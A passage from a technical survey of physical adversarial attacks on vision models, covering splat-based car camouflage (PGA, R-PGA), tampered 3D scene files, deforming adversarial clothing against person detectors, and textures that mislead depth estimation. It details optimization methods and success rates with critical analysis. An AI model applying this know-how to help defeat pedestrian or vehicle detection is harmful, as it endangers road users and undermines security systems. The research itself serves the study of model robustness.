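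TT3D optimizes the grid features and the network's weights, which the object's surface points share, rather than optimizing texels or vertices directly. This makes it harder for the optimization to produce the isolated specks of colour and sharp spikes that a mesh attack can create, which tend to depend on one particular model or renderer. Huang and colleagues credit this choice for objects that look natural and also transfer to classifiers they did not use in the optimization. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* also reports transfer to other renderers and to detection and captioning. Targeted transfer is the hard part of this claim, since MeshAdv's targeted attacks had mostly failed when only the renderer changed.

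To print an object, Huang and colleagues flattened the mesh into UV coordinates with the program XAtlas and wrote the field's colours into ordinary texture images. They then 3D-printed the objects and tested them with a camera. The radiance field was therefore a design tool, and the finished objects were coloured prints like the turtle.

ViewFool (2022), by several of the same researchers, leaves the object alone and searches for camera positions from which a classifier misreads it. Alcorn and colleagues had needed detailed 3D models for this kind of search, but a radiance field of a real object is enough for ViewFool. It looks for a distribution $p$ of viewpoints $v$ that maximizes

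$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\ell(g(R(v)),\,y)\big] + \lambda H(p),$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's ordinary loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong, and $H$ is the entropy, which is higher for a more spread-out distribution. Without the entropy term, the search would settle on the single worst viewpoint. That viewpoint might owe its effect to a flaw in the reconstruction, and a person with a camera would probably miss it by a few degrees anyway. With the entropy term, the search favours whole regions of bad viewpoints. ViewFool is mainly useful for finding weaknesses in a classifier.

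### A different pattern for each camera

Splats became the more popular choice for car camouflage, but the way they represent colour can ruin an attack. Spherical harmonics make a splat's colour depend on the viewing direction, so that a reconstruction can imitate gloss. With harmonics up to order 2, a splat has nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue, or 27 in total. Only the first of the nine, the zero-order term, is the same in every direction.

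A splat on a car's roof is visible from both sides of the car. Suppose its red value is $k_0 + k_1\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0° for the left camera and 180° for the right. More red helps the attack in the left view (a loss gradient of −1) and harms it equally in the right view (+1). The gradient for $k_0$ is −1 + 1 = 0, and the gradient for $k_1$ is (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −2, so the optimizer leaves $k_0$ unchanged and raises $k_1$. Raising $k_1$ by 0.1 increases the red value by 0.1 in the left view and decreases it by 0.1 in the right, which lowers the loss in both views.

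Ordinary paint can't show each camera a different pattern of the designer's choice. Glossy paint does change with the viewing angle, but it does so by reflecting its surroundings. A designer who optimized all 27 coefficients could therefore get near-perfect results on screen from a texture that can't be printed. EOT doesn't reveal the problem, because the attack succeeds in every sampled view.

In *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with PGA, which they describe as the first physical attack based on splats. They solved it by updating only the zero-order term. In the roof example, the updates from the two views then cancel, and the optimizer has to find a different colour that helps, as it would with real paint.

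Splats hidden under the surface are another problem. From a new angle, they can cover or mix with the splats that carry the pattern. PGA uses the penalties of an existing method, SuGaR, to keep splats on the surface during reconstruction, and later uses SuGaR to turn the finished splats into a mesh. Without these precautions, the rendered pattern visibly changes as the camera moves.

### PGA's optimization and results

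PGA processes the views one at a time. For each view, it changes the colours until the detector misses the car or it reaches a limit of 20 steps. This avoids running more steps on views where the attack has already succeeded.

Before each update, the program also adds noise to the background to help the detector find the car. With $k_0$ as the colours, $M$ as a mask of the car and $\eta$ as the noise, the problem becomes

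$$\min_{k_0}\;\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell_{\text{det}}\big(I(k_0)+\eta\,(1-M)\big).$$

The pattern has to succeed even when the background works against it, so it should depend less on any particular street.

The idea is sensible, but the noise is very weak. Its limit $\epsilon$ is 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When Lou and colleagues reduced the limit to a tenth of that, Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 changed only from 2.5% to 3.0%. In the main paper, they report 3.6% for the full method, compared with 8.1% and 10.2% for the reduced versions, and credit both the background noise and the consistency measures. Noise this faint seems unlikely to explain an improvement of several points. Some of the gain may come from differences between runs.

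The weight on appearance made a much bigger difference. PGA penalizes colours that a printer can't produce, colours far from the main colours of the surroundings, and large changes to the original coefficients. Faster R-CNN scored 2.5% on the car with a weight of 0.1 and 88% with a weight of 1, so the attack had practically no effect unless the pattern stood out.

For the main comparison, Lou and colleagues reconstructed a car from CARLA images and covered only part of its body. They optimized the pattern against Faster R-CNN and tested it from 1,440 camera positions and conditions. The table gives AP@0.5, averaged over four detectors and two kinds of weather:

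| Distance | Unpainted | RAUCA, part of the car | PGA, part of the car | RAUCA, full car | PGA, full car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 73.7% | 37.2% | 23.5% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 m | 88.6% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| 15 m | 89.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 m | 90.2% | 49.5% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 5.9% |

PGA was ahead in every comparison, by 14 to 29 points when the pattern covered part of the car and by 4 to 7 points when it covered the whole car. Coverage mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Transfer was also uneven. On the partly covered car at 10 metres in sunny weather, Faster R-CNN fell to 1.4%, while YOLOv5, which the designers had not used, still scored 45.5%.

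PGA was again less effective from low camera angles. Averaged over distance and weather, Faster R-CNN reached 21.0% on the PGA car from 20° above the horizontal, and 4.6% or less from 30° upwards. The test included no views from below 20°.

Lou and colleagues also tried other objects in CARLA. Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 fell from 100% to 12.7% on a pedestrian, from 67% to 0% on a fire hydrant and from 68% to 0% on a bench. YOLOv5 still reached 81% on the pedestrian. For infrared cameras, they proposed sticking pieces of aerogel, an insulating material, on a car to make parts of it look colder. They showed example images but reported no success rates.

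The strongest argument for splats is that they make it possible to attack a real car without a mesh of that model or a simulator. The team filmed a Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan from a drone, reconstructed it from 282 frames and printed the resulting adversarial pattern on stickers. Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 on new drone footage fell from 88.5% to 25.7%. However, the team did not film the car with random stickers as a control.

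### Separating the paint from the light

PGA's fix makes the colour change the same for every camera, but the colour being changed still includes the original lighting. Suppose a door with an albedo of 0.8 was in the shade, with a shading of 0.3. The splat then stores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. It doesn't record the shading separately, so the optimizer may raise the value to 0.6. The door would need an albedo of 2 to look like that in the same shade, which is impossible. Printing the stored 0.24 as if it were the albedo would make the door too dark, with a brightness of only 0.07 in the same shade instead of 0.24.

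The designer also can't change the weather, because the reconstruction contains only one set of lighting conditions. PGA can randomly brighten or darken the whole image, but it can't change the direction of the sunlight on the car.

*R-PGA* (March 2026), from largely the same team, replaces the harmonics with physical properties. Each splat has an albedo, a roughness, a metallic value and a normal taken from its shortest axis. An environment map supplies the direct light, and the renderer computes the colour from the rendering equation with the standard Disney BRDF.

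In the usual version of this model, a surface with albedo $a$ and metallic value $m$ has a diffuse reflectance of $(1-m)\,a$ and a specular (mirror-like) reflectance, viewed head-on, of $0.04\,(1-m)+a\,m$. With an albedo of 0.8, a non-metal therefore reflects 80% of the light diffusely and 4% specularly, while a metal reflects 80% specularly and none diffusely. Roughness determines how blurred the specular reflection is.

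The attack changes only the albedo, which has one value for all directions and must lie between 0 and 1. The pattern therefore stays the same when the camera moves and the reflections shift, or when the designer changes the lighting by replacing the environment map. Being able to change the lighting is the more important advance. *R-PGA* presents the albedo-only attack as the solution to inconsistency between views, but PGA's zero-order restriction had already removed most of that inconsistency.

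Separating albedo from shading is sometimes a guess. A pixel value of 0.24 fits an albedo of 0.8 with a shading of 0.3 just as well as an albedo of 0.3 with a shading of 0.8. Photographs from many sides reduce this ambiguity, because neighbouring parts of a car share the same sky, but they don't eliminate it. The team used CARLA images for its main test, so it could have compared the recovered albedo with the car's true texture, but it reported no such comparison.

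When the team tried to separate material and light for the whole street, the reconstruction collapsed. Few photographs show the edges of the scene well, so errors in shape led to errors in material and light, which made the shape worse. *R-PGA* therefore uses splats only for the car. An image-translation model repaints the original background to match the new light, using the new environment map and the change in the car's appearance. The team trained this model on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, with each pair showing the same view in two kinds of weather.

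### Spending more time on hard conditions

EOT minimizes the average loss, so a pattern can score well while failing badly from a few angles. The team mapped the failures of three earlier EOT-based methods and found that all three failed at similar angles. It attributes this to the car's shape and unpainted parts, which fits the earlier finding about tyres in low views.

*R-PGA* divides all combinations of distance, angle and light into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After a view from bin $i$ produces the loss $\ell_i$, the program updates the score and samples the next conditions with probability $P_i$:

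$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\,s_i + 0.5\,\ell_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1.$$

Every score starts at 10. If the first view from a bin has a loss of 0.5, the bin's score drops to 5.25, and the bin becomes about 115 times less likely to be chosen than an untried one. The program therefore tries nearly all the bins before it returns to any. Later, the scores approach the actual losses. For three bins with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities are 47%, 32% and 21%.

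The paper proves that this sampling follows the gradient of a smooth stand-in for the worst case,

$$\tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{q} e^{\ell_j/\tau},$$

which is never below the largest loss and never more than $\tau\log q$ above it, where $q$ is the number of bins. The proof treats the scores as current losses, although they are running averages.

More importantly, the guarantee is weak with the paper's settings. If the loss for one view is the detector's confidence, it lies between 0 and 1. With 100 bins and $\tau = 1$, the margin $\log 100$ is 4.6, far more than the range of the loss. If one bin has a loss of 0.9 and the other 99 have a loss of 0.1, the hard bin gets 2.2% of the samples instead of the 1% it would get by chance. The method favours hard conditions, but it is much closer to an average than to a worst-case search. A smaller $\tau$ would give hard bins more of the samples, at the risk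 of neglecting the easier views.

### How much each part contributes

The digital comparison covers six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera elevations from 0° to 90° and 18 directions, or 4,320 images for each texture. The designers had access only to YOLOv3's gradients. The table gives AP@0.5 for the three most effective methods in the test:

| Detector | Unmodified | RAUCA-E2E | PGA | R-PGA |
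|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 52.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| YOLOX | 74.0% | 13.0% | 30.2% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8% | 3.9% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 73.1% | 40.4% | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Published average | 61.3% | 13.3% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Two of the published averages don't match the figures above them. The six results average 63.0% for the unmodified car and 14.0% for RAUCA-E2E. The averages for PGA and R-PGA are correct, and the ranking stays the same.

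R-PGA barely improves on PGA against YOLOv3, where there was little room for improvement. It gains most on detectors that the designers had not used, especially YOLOX, where PGA was much less effective than the mesh method RAUCA-E2E. So a more realistic splat model does not guarantee better transfer, and varied lighting may have helped R-PGA more than photographic detail did.

YOLOv3 reached only 52.5% on the unmodified car in this test, compared with about 90% in Liang and colleagues' tests. The figure is lower because this test includes more steep views from above, which reduce the figures for every method.

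The team also removed one part of R-PGA at a time. Without the separation of material and light, the average rose from 6.8% to 12.6%. Without the repainted background it was 10.7%, and without the hard-condition sampling it was 9.7%. Each part seems to help, the separation most of all. The paper gives only one figure for each version, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs.

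*R-PGA* criticizes earlier work for relying on CARLA, but in this comparison it uses CARLA images to build its splats and train its background model, and it runs the test in CARLA too. The result supports the claim that R-PGA's pattern works well under changing views and light in that simulator, but it can't show whether splats reduce the gap between simulation and reality. YOLOv3 still reached 28% on a printed toy car with the pattern.

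### Tampering with the scene file

An attacker who doesn't need to print the object can exploit view-dependent colour. People share splat scenes online, and developers use such scenes to train or test robots and self-driving cars. An attacker could target a file's users by altering it before they download it.

In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated two versions of this. In CLOAK, the attacker controls only the images used to build the scene. The team rendered a car from 210 positions in Blender. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 from above, and showed a stop sign in 20 from behind. The splats reproduced all three appearances. YOLOv8 detected the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 views from above.

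The experiment gives no detection count for the ordinary car seen from above, a view in which detectors often struggle anyway. It also differs in kind from the turtle experiment. An image of an asphalt-coloured car contains little that looks like a car, so YOLOv8's output may have been correct for that image. CLOAK exploits users' trust in the scene more than a flaw in the detector.

DAGGER comes closer to an ordinary adversarial attack. The attacker has the scene file and white-box access to the detector, and changes the splats directly. With $\Theta$ as the chosen splat parameters, $\Theta_0$ as their original values and $\mathcal{L}$ as a loss that is high when the attack works, each step is

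$$\Theta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\Theta-\Theta_0\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(\Theta+\gamma\,\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}\big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves the parameters back to the nearest permitted values if the total change exceeds $\epsilon$. The method allows changes to position, size, rotation and transparency, but Hull and colleagues changed only the colours of the target object. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN classified a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. They optimized these attacks for chosen viewpoints and used the full set of harmonic coefficients, the freedom that PGA had to give up.

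Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, needed neither the original photographs nor access to a detector. Their attacker downloads a finished scene, renders it from chosen directions, and asks an image generator to edit those pictures, for example by removing a car. The attacker then fits the scene to the edited pictures $\tilde{x}_c$ in the target directions and to the original renderings $x_c$ everywhere else:

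$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{target}} D\big(R(\theta,c),\tilde{x}_c\big) + \beta\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{others}} D\big(R(\theta,c),x_c\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two images. The second sum keeps the edit in its place. Spherical harmonics of low order vary slowly with direction, so an edit meant for overhead cameras would otherwise spill into lower views. When the team set $\beta$ to zero, the attack stayed just as strong in the target directions, but the object also looked wrong from elsewhere.

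The program regularly renders the partly altered scene and edits the new images, so the target images stay consistent with the splats as they change. Hull and colleagues report success against several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR. This broad transfer is less surprising than it would be for a painted car, because any detector should miss a car that no longer appears in the image.

The attack kept 97.5% of its effectiveness against DEGauss and 93.9% against DefenseSplat, two published defences that the team had to rebuild because their code was not public. A user could render a downloaded scene with only the zero-order colours and look for objects that change, but this would also remove genuine reflections and might miss a false pattern on splats that are visible only from above.

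Hull and colleagues explicitly exclude printed objects from their threat model. Their attack depends on colours that change with viewing direction, so a printer could reproduce the pattern shown to one group of cameras but could not hide it from the others.

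## Clothing that deforms with the body

Unlike a car, a shirt changes shape as its wearer walks. If a fold hides the middle 3 cm of a pattern that is 10 cm wide, the two outer pieces appear edge to edge in the image instead of 3 cm apart. On the side of the chest, where the surface faces 60° away from the camera, a 10 cm stretch of pattern looks 5 cm wide. A swinging arm also covers part of the shirt, and the pattern doesn't line up across a seam.

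The gradient with respect to the texture remains easy to compute when clothing deforms, because the pattern doesn't affect how the cloth moves. A designer can therefore generate the deformed shape first, without derivatives, and then work out which texels each pixel shows. The hard part is finding realistic deformations for EOT to average over.

The studies below all test clothing meant to hide the wearer from a person detector. They count a frame as a success if no "person" box above a confidence threshold overlaps the wearer by more than a set amount, though both thresholds vary between studies. The detectors tested date from 2015 to 2023, so the success rates may not apply to newer ones, but the comparisons between methods are still informative.

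### Warping a flat pattern

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, modelled moving cloth with a thin-plate spline. This is a smooth map that carries a few control points to given positions and bends everything between them as little as possible, like a thin metal sheet. The horizontal displacement of a point $(x, y)$ is

$$\Delta(x,y) = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + \sum_i c_i\,U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r,$$

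where $r_i$ is the distance from the point to control point $i$. The terms with $a$ shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the terms with $c$ bend it locally. A second formula of the same kind gives the vertical displacement. The program finds the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations, which require every control point to land in the right place.

For example, a square of cloth 10 cm wide might have control points at its centre and corners. If the centre moves 2 cm to the right and the corners stay still, the spline moves the middle of each edge by 0.7 cm, and a point halfway between there and the centre by 1.5 cm.

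To get realistic warps, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, collecting 2,003 frames from 40 videos. Software located up to 128 checkerboard corners in each frame, and matching these corners between two frames gave the control points. They then optimized a flat colour pattern. The program warped the pattern, pasted it onto the shirt in each frame, and varied the scale, rotation, brightness and blur. It adjusted the pattern to lower the highest probability that the detector gave to any "person" box.

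For the physical test, they printed the patterns on white T-shirts and filmed the wearers walking with one or two other people, indoors and outdoors. They compared their pattern with one optimized without the spline and with an older patch that Thys and colleagues had designed for a person to hold up on cardboard. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded:

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
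|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| With the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

All three patterns covered the same area, so the difference of 20 to 27 points between the last two rows comes from modelling deformation.

The spline can move or squeeze cloth, but it can't put one part behind another. It raised the success rate from 27% to 53% when the wearer crouched, but only from 26% to 32% when the wearer sat down, which hid more of the shirt. The filming method may also have left out the deepest folds, because the program ignored checkerboard corners that it couldn't find in both frames.

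A single patch on the chest is also limited by viewing angle. The T-shirt worked well up to 20° from straight ahead and 4 metres away, but its success rate fell sharply at 30°, where part of the pattern was out of the camera's view.

### A pattern that works from any crop

Repeating a patch all over the shirt doesn't fully solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies and may never see a complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, called this the segment-missing problem. They considered rendering a 3D model of a dressed person, but thought rendering couldn't reproduce the natural deformation of clothes well enough. Instead, they looked for a texture that would work from any crop, so it would matter less which piece the camera saw.

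The method first trains a small network that turns a grid of random numbers into a patch. Every layer applies the same operation at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger piece of cloth with the same kind of pattern. It then freezes the network and optimizes a tile of 4 × 4 grid cells with 128 numbers each, 2,048 in total.

The network needs a grid of 9 × 9 cells to make one patch, so the program repeats the tile in both directions and takes a random crop of the result. If the tile has four columns, a crop that starts in the third reads columns 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and 3. Every crop contains each cell of the tile at least four times, so each step updates the whole tile. The repeating pattern also has no outer edge, so a tailor can order as much cloth as the garment needs.

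The program pastes each patch onto people in ordinary photographs, randomly varying its size, brightness and contrast and applying a random thin-plate warp. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) notes that this is still a patch attack during optimization, even though the result is a full garment.

Hu and colleagues tested parts of the method separately by pasting random crops onto photographs and measuring YOLOv2's average precision, which they defined as 100% without a patch. Random colours lowered it to 96%. The cardboard patch reduced it to 35% when fully visible, but random crops from repeated copies of that patch reduced it only to 83%. With random crops, the full method reduced it to 36%, the network without the optimized tile to 47%, and a repeating tile of pixels without the network to 66%, so most of the benefit came from the network.

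Directly optimizing a single pattern of 900 × 900 pixels hardly worked, and the detector's average precision was still 86%. This is probably because each crop of 150 × 150 pixels updated less than 3% of the pattern.

For the physical test, a tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from printed polyester. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away and 1.38 metres above the ground, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, from YOLOv3 in 70%, from Faster R-CNN in 93% and from Mask R-CNN in 86%. Clothes with random colours hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 9% of frames and from the other detectors in 0%. The YOLOv3 figures are for images at half their normal size.

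The attack on YOLOv2 almost always worked from the front and back, but it was weaker from the side, where less of the cloth is visible.

### A body in many poses

A 3D model can represent the arm that covers the chest. The usual choice is SMPL, a body mesh with 72 pose values, three for each of 24 joints. A change of pose moves each vertex $v$ to

$$v' = \sum_k w_k\,G_k v,$$

where $G_k$ is the movement of bone $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Suppose a vertex at the elbow is 4 cm from the joint and belongs half to the upper arm and half to the forearm. When the elbow bends by 90°, the upper arm leaves the vertex at (0, 4) and the forearm carries it to (4, 0), so it ends up at (2, 2). That is only 2.8 cm from the joint, and SMPL adds learned corrections to repair such dents.

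According to *RenderBender*, Maesumi and colleagues (2021) put adversarial clothing on SMPL bodies with UV maps, and subdivided the mesh in Blender to get a finer texture. The pattern follows the limbs and is hidden correctly when they block it. But the clothes are effectively painted on the skin, so they don't wrinkle, hang loose or slide. A thin-plate spline imitates wrinkles but doesn't model limbs.

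*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) combined 3D clothes with thin-plate warps. Its attack is known as AdvCaT, or AdvCamou in some later papers. The pattern imitates ordinary camouflage, with patches in a few flat colours. This looks less odd than an unconstrained pattern, but it is harder to optimize with gradients because the discrete choice between colours such as green and brown for each texel has no useful derivative.

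### Making colour choices differentiable

The solution is a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Each colour $k$ has a score $s_k$ at each texel. During optimization the texel is a blend of all the colours, with the weights

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(s_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+g_j)/\tau}}, \qquad g_k = -\log(-\log u_k),$$

where $u_k$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how close the blend is to a single colour.

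Suppose green has a score of 1.0 and brown 0.5, and the noise is 0.1 for green and 0.9 for brown. The totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so with $\tau = 0.3$ the texel is 27% green and 73% brown. Raising green's score by 0.01 raises its share by about 0.7 percentage points, so the optimizer has a slope to follow. With $\tau = 0.05$, the texel would be 99.8% brown, much closer to real camouflage, but the slope would be 13 times smaller.

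The noise gives brown the larger share in this draw, although green has the higher score. Green has the larger share in 62% of draws. The pattern therefore has to work with either colour where their scores are close, and the optimizer can separate the scores where the choice matters.

The scores depend on control points scattered over the garment. Each point belongs to one colour and raises that colour's score nearby, so moving a point shifts the border between two patches. A penalty keeps the points from bunching together. A later version of the method uses six colours with 600 points each, so the optimizer adjusts 7,200 coordinates per garment instead of changing texels directly.

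In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) argue that optimizing camouflage as a whole makes it hard to refine local details. They instead build the camouflage from learnable tiles, so the optimizer can adjust both the local patterns and their arrangement. They also made the clothes and tested them across various distances, angles and backgrounds.

### Learning the body from video

*UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) replaces the standard body mesh with a dynamic radiance field, trained on a video of one person, that can render that person in new poses. For each pixel, the field outputs a body part and UV coordinates, such as "left arm, (0.3, 0.7)", and a separate texture supplies the colour.

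The gradient therefore doesn't have to pass through the radiance field. Li and colleagues could change the clothes and render an image in less than half a second, compared with 15 minutes to five hours for other dynamic radiance fields. They also removed the viewing direction from the colour calculation, so the optimized pattern can't change with the camera angle.

The method optimizes the random noise from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, starts. The generator turns this noise into a patch in ten steps. The program then repeats the patch over the clothes and warps it with a thin-plate spline to imitate wrinkles. A gradient-free search finds a good starting point for the noise, and gradient descent then refines it.

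To sample poses, Li and colleagues estimated poses from the target's video, added others from a public dataset, and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the combined set. Each round of optimization used 100 random combinations of pose, camera, light and background. The cameras were on all sides, up to 30° above the horizontal.

The tests used 1,000 random poses. When optimized with a single fixed pose, the diffusion-generated texture hid the person from Faster R-CNN (which the paper also calls Fast R-CNN) in 25% of images. The rate rose to 83% with poses taken from a video and 86% with poses from the fitted distribution. For YOLOv3, the three rates were 28%, 82% and 88%. Varying the poses greatly improved the results, but generating new ones added only 3 to 6 percentage points over using those from a video.

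The last comparison also favours the fitted distribution, because the 1,000 test poses came from it. On five recorded motion sequences not used in the optimization, the average success rate was 79%. When Li and colleagues optimized a pattern on one person and tested it on another, the rate fell by between 20% and 35%.

The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate for Faster R-CNN, 92.7%. For that figure, a box counts as a detection only if its overlap with the person exceeds 0.5, so the attack also succeeds when the detector finds the person but draws a poor box. The 86% figure is for an overlap threshold of 0.1.

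The physical test used radiance fields trained on video of five people, and patterns printed on long-sleeved tops and trousers. The rates for Faster R-CNN were 82% in one test, 92% to 98% in a second test across six places and times of day, and 80% to 84% in a third test in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library. In the second test, the wearers moved freely and the cameras were at most 5 metres away, but the paper doesn't explain why that test's rates were so much higher.

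### Simulating the fabric

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) added an explicit model of the cloth. They animated a walking SMPL body and simulated its clothing with HOOD, a neural network that predicts how fabric bends, stretches and touches the body. They varied the fabric from light and soft to heavy and stiff, and fixed it to the body at the neck, shoulder seams and waist to prevent drift.

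The outfit is a T-shirt, trousers and a hat. The colours and the initial layout of the control points come from photographs of real clothes, and the program restricts the colours to ones a printer can reproduce. The cloth simulator must contribute zero to the gradient because moving a colour doesn't move the fabric, although the paper describes the gradient as passing back through both the renderer and the simulator.

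A detector that misses a person in most frames of a video may still detect them in one. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each frame a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. *R-PGA* used the same kind of formula to choose difficult conditions, but Zhou and colleagues' exponent is twice as large. In the earlier example of one hard case among a hundred, the hard frame would get 4.8% of the weight, compared with 2.2% under *R-PGA*'s formula.

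They optimized the outfit against YOLOv3, made the clothes, and recorded 48 short videos of each version from a camera 2.5 to 3 metres high. They also left out one part of the method at a time. The table gives the average share of frames in which the attack succeeded, and the share of worn videos in which the detector missed the person from beginning to end:

| Version | Frames, digital | Frames, worn | Whole videos, worn |
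|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.7% | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat pattern | 70.9% | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| No extra weight on difficult frames | 86.1% | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Even the complete outfit failed in at least one frame of most videos, and these videos lasted only about three seconds.

Leaving out the cloth simulation had the largest effect, about 30 points in the worn test. But other results in the paper complicate the explanation. In the digital test, the 2022 texture of Hu and colleagues reached 81%, well above the 58% for the version without simulation, although its designers had used no 3D garment. None of the older patterns' success rates changed by more than about four points between denim, cotton and chiffon, which doesn't support the paper's claim that they degrade substantially when the material changes. Cloth simulation may matter most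 for a pattern limited to a few natural colours, because its attack is weaker to begin with.

All the digital tests used cameras 40° to 70° above the horizontal, and the tests with people wearing the clothing aimed for about 65°. Those angles are realistic for a security camera near the ceiling but not for a camera on a car. Three older attacks hid the person in 7% to 23% of frames from 40°, but in 53% to 59% from 70°. YOLOv3 may therefore miss many people from steep angles whatever they wear, but the comparison can't check this because it doesn't include an ordinary outfit.

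### Better deformation or more cloth?

Adversarial clothes became more effective partly because they became larger. In the 2022 tests against YOLOv2, dresses succeeded in 89% of frames, T-shirts in 77% and skirts in 29%, all with the same kind of texture. Li and colleagues measured the effect of coverage more directly by putting their pattern on different parts of the same simulated bodies:

| Area with the pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
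|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23% | 41% |
| Upper body and arms | 47% | 65% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56% | 67% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84% | 88% |

The increase from the first row to the last is 61 points for Faster R-CNN, about as large as the increase from using varied poses. The two effects depend on each other. A pattern on the whole outfit optimized for one pose reached only 25%, and a pattern on the upper body alone optimized for varied poses reached 23%.

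The hat's contribution of about 24 points also comes from coverage. The simulation treated the hat as a rigid dome, so cloth modelling played no part. Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to find people. The high camera probably adds to the hat's effect, since a hat takes up much more of the picture from above than from eye level.

A better body model helps much less when the wearer stands still. With pose sampling switched off, *UV-Attack* reports 98% for its own pattern on Faster R-CNN and 97% for AdvCaT. With varied poses, the figures were 86% and 26%. Movement is therefore the likely reason for the gap, although Li and colleagues had to rebuild AdvCaT in their own renderer.

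Such rebuilt comparisons can give very different results. On YOLOv3 with the same overlap threshold, Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 81% for the 2022 texture and 41% for AdvCaT, while Li and colleagues report 8% and 23%, which reverses the ranking. Confidence thresholds don't explain Li and colleagues' low figure for the 2022 texture, because the threshold they used makes success easier. Zhou and colleagues placed their cameras much higher and simulated only a walking person, while Li and colleagues tested many poses with patterns they had optimized for a single pose.

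## Textures against depth estimation, face recognition and robot control

The clothes only had to stop a detector from drawing a box around the wearer. A designer who wants to mislead another kind of model can keep the renderer and change the loss. The target $y'$ in the general formula $\ell(g(R(\theta)), y')$ can be a class, a distance, another person's face or a movement of a robot arm.

### Making a car seem further away

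Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to every point in a single image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, altered images so that a car's estimated distance rose from 20 metres to 80, for example. Later attacks used printed patches, which change the estimate only in a small area. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, covered the whole vehicle with a texture. Their attack, 3D²Fool, minimizes

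$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathrm{MSE}\big(D(x)^{-1}\odot m,\; 0\big),$$

where $D(x)$ is the estimated distance at each pixel, $m$ is a mask of the vehicle, and MSE is the mean squared error. The inverse of a distance approaches zero only as the distance approaches infinity, so the loss pushes the car into the background.

A pixel with an estimated distance of 5 metres contributes 0.04 to the sum, and raising the estimate to 6 metres lowers this by 0.012. At 20 metres, an extra metre lowers the contribution by only 0.0002. The optimization therefore concentrates on the parts of the car that still look close. Two further terms smooth the pattern and keep its colours near a palette of ten printable ones.

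To make the pattern fit many objects, 3D²Fool optimizes a small square called a seed, 128 pixels wide. At each step, the program may flip or rotate the seed. It then repeats the seed six times in each direction and cuts out a random piece 512 pixels wide. Each piece contains every pixel of the seed 16 times, so the seed can't become tuned to one spot on one car's UV map. Neural 3D Mesh Renderer draws the car with this texture. The program then adds glare, shadow, rain or fog and pastes the car into a CARLA street.

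For the test, the simulator applied the finished pattern to each object with world-aligned mapping. The table gives the average depth error on cars, in metres. The earlier patch is the most effective of four that Zheng and colleagues retrained and spread over the car in the same way:

| Depth model | Unpainted | Random colours | Earlier patch | 3D²Fool | Share of car off by over 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
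| Monodepth2 | 1.25 | 3.07 | 6.88 | 12.75 | 50% |
| Depthhints | 1.12 | 2.83 | 6.05 | 10.31 | 41% |
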